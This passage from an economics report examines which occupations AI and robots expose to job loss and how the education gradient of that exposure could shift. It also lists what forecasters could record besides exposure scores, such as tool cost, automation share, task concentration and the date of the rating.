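Occupations with high scores on this index and low beta scores cover 3.3% of the 94 million American positions in the researchers' data, or about 3 million. They pay about $76,000 on average, compared with $94,000 for all positions, and are more often outside large cities. The data come from online professional profiles, which probably include few low-paid manual workers, so both averages look high. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink infer that workers in these occupations are likely to be among the least able to adapt to losing a job, though they did not score the workers'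 adaptive capacity.

Three different models gave nearly the same order of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model did the rating. It could still be wrong in ways the models share. It is also uncertain whether anyone will build the practice environment. An error in a reactor control room is far more harmful than one in a payroll file, and regulators will want a person responsible for it. The index is most useful as a watch list of jobs that language-based ratings leave out.

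### Whether the gradient could turn again

Even if each technology keeps its own education gradient, the gradient for both combined depends on how much of the feasible work firms hand over to each. The invented economy of warehouse workers and analysts at the start of this report makes the relationship exact. School leavers had an exposure of 0.59 to robots and 0.41 to language models, and graduates had 0.17 and 0.83. Let r be the share of robot-feasible work that firms automate and s the share of software-feasible work. Then:

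school leavers: 0.59r + 0.41s

graduates: 0.17r + 0.83s

gap = 0.42 × (s − r)

Graduates lose more work to machines than non-graduates do as long as software spreads further than robots. The gap closes if the two spread equally far, and non-graduates lose more if robots spread further.

Robots could do tasks that take up 34% of working time, but they are competitive in tasks that take up only 0.3%, so r is at most about 0.01 today. If s were 0.3, the gap would be 0.12. On past price trends, r would reach 10 / 34 = 0.29 in 40 years. The gradient would then be almost flat if software had not spread any further, but it probably will have. If robot prices fell by 10% a year, r would reach 0.29 in about 12 years. A general return to the old gradient before the late 2030s would therefore need robot prices to fall several times faster than they have, or the spread of software to stall.

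The gradient could flatten sooner for other reasons. Recent Claude users bring lower-wage tasks than early users did, and reinforcement learning could extend software to control rooms and railways, where many workers have no degree. Better models would counter this by completing more of the legal and analytical tasks that workers now reject. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

Many people could lose work even if the gradient were flat. If robots and software both spread to half of the work they could do, each group in the invented economy would lose half of its work, and the gap between the groups would be zero. For a school leaver choosing a career, the share of work lost would matter more than the gap.

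### What to record besides exposure

Two jobs with the same exposure can have very different prospects, so a forecast that lists only exposure leaves out most of what a worker needs to know. The table shows two hypothetical jobs with equal exposure.

| | Order clerk | Claims adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the tool per £1 of wages saved | £0.10 | £1.20 |
| Share of recorded use that is automated | 70% | 20% |
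| Concentration of exposure | 0 | 0.25 |
| Date of the rating | Mid-2023 | Mid-2026 |

The adviser's firm would lose money by installing the tool today. The cost estimate should cover the whole job because, as in the welding example, a robot can be good value for one task and far too expensive for the rest. It should also account for wages, since the same tool is worth buying for a well-paid job but not for a badly paid one.

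The share of AI use that automates tasks matters because young people's employment in the American payroll records fell mainly in occupations where people use AI this way. This share changes when companies release new products, so a forecaster should record which product the figure comes from.

Concentration also distinguishes the two jobs, because the adviser can move freed time to tasks that software can't do, but the clerk can't. The researcher already has a score for each task, so measuring concentration requires no extra data.

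The date of an exposure rating may be the easiest item to record and the easiest to forget. Ratings by Dominski and colleagues showed that exposure rises as models improve. The clerk's 0.50 dates from mid-2023 and is probably too low now, while the adviser's 0.50 is recent, so the matching scores don't reflect equal exposure. The same problem affects the government's categories and any study that uses the 2023 beta scores to explain hiring in 2026.

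A forecaster should also write down what a straight line through the last ten years would predict for each occupation. Official projections have struggled to be more accurate than that line, and a new index that is no more accurate adds no information beyond the trend, however detailed its ratings are. The government will publish projections for 2026 to 2036 in 2027, and researchers could run the same test on the forecasts now being made from robot prices, patents and practice environments if they keep the original scores.
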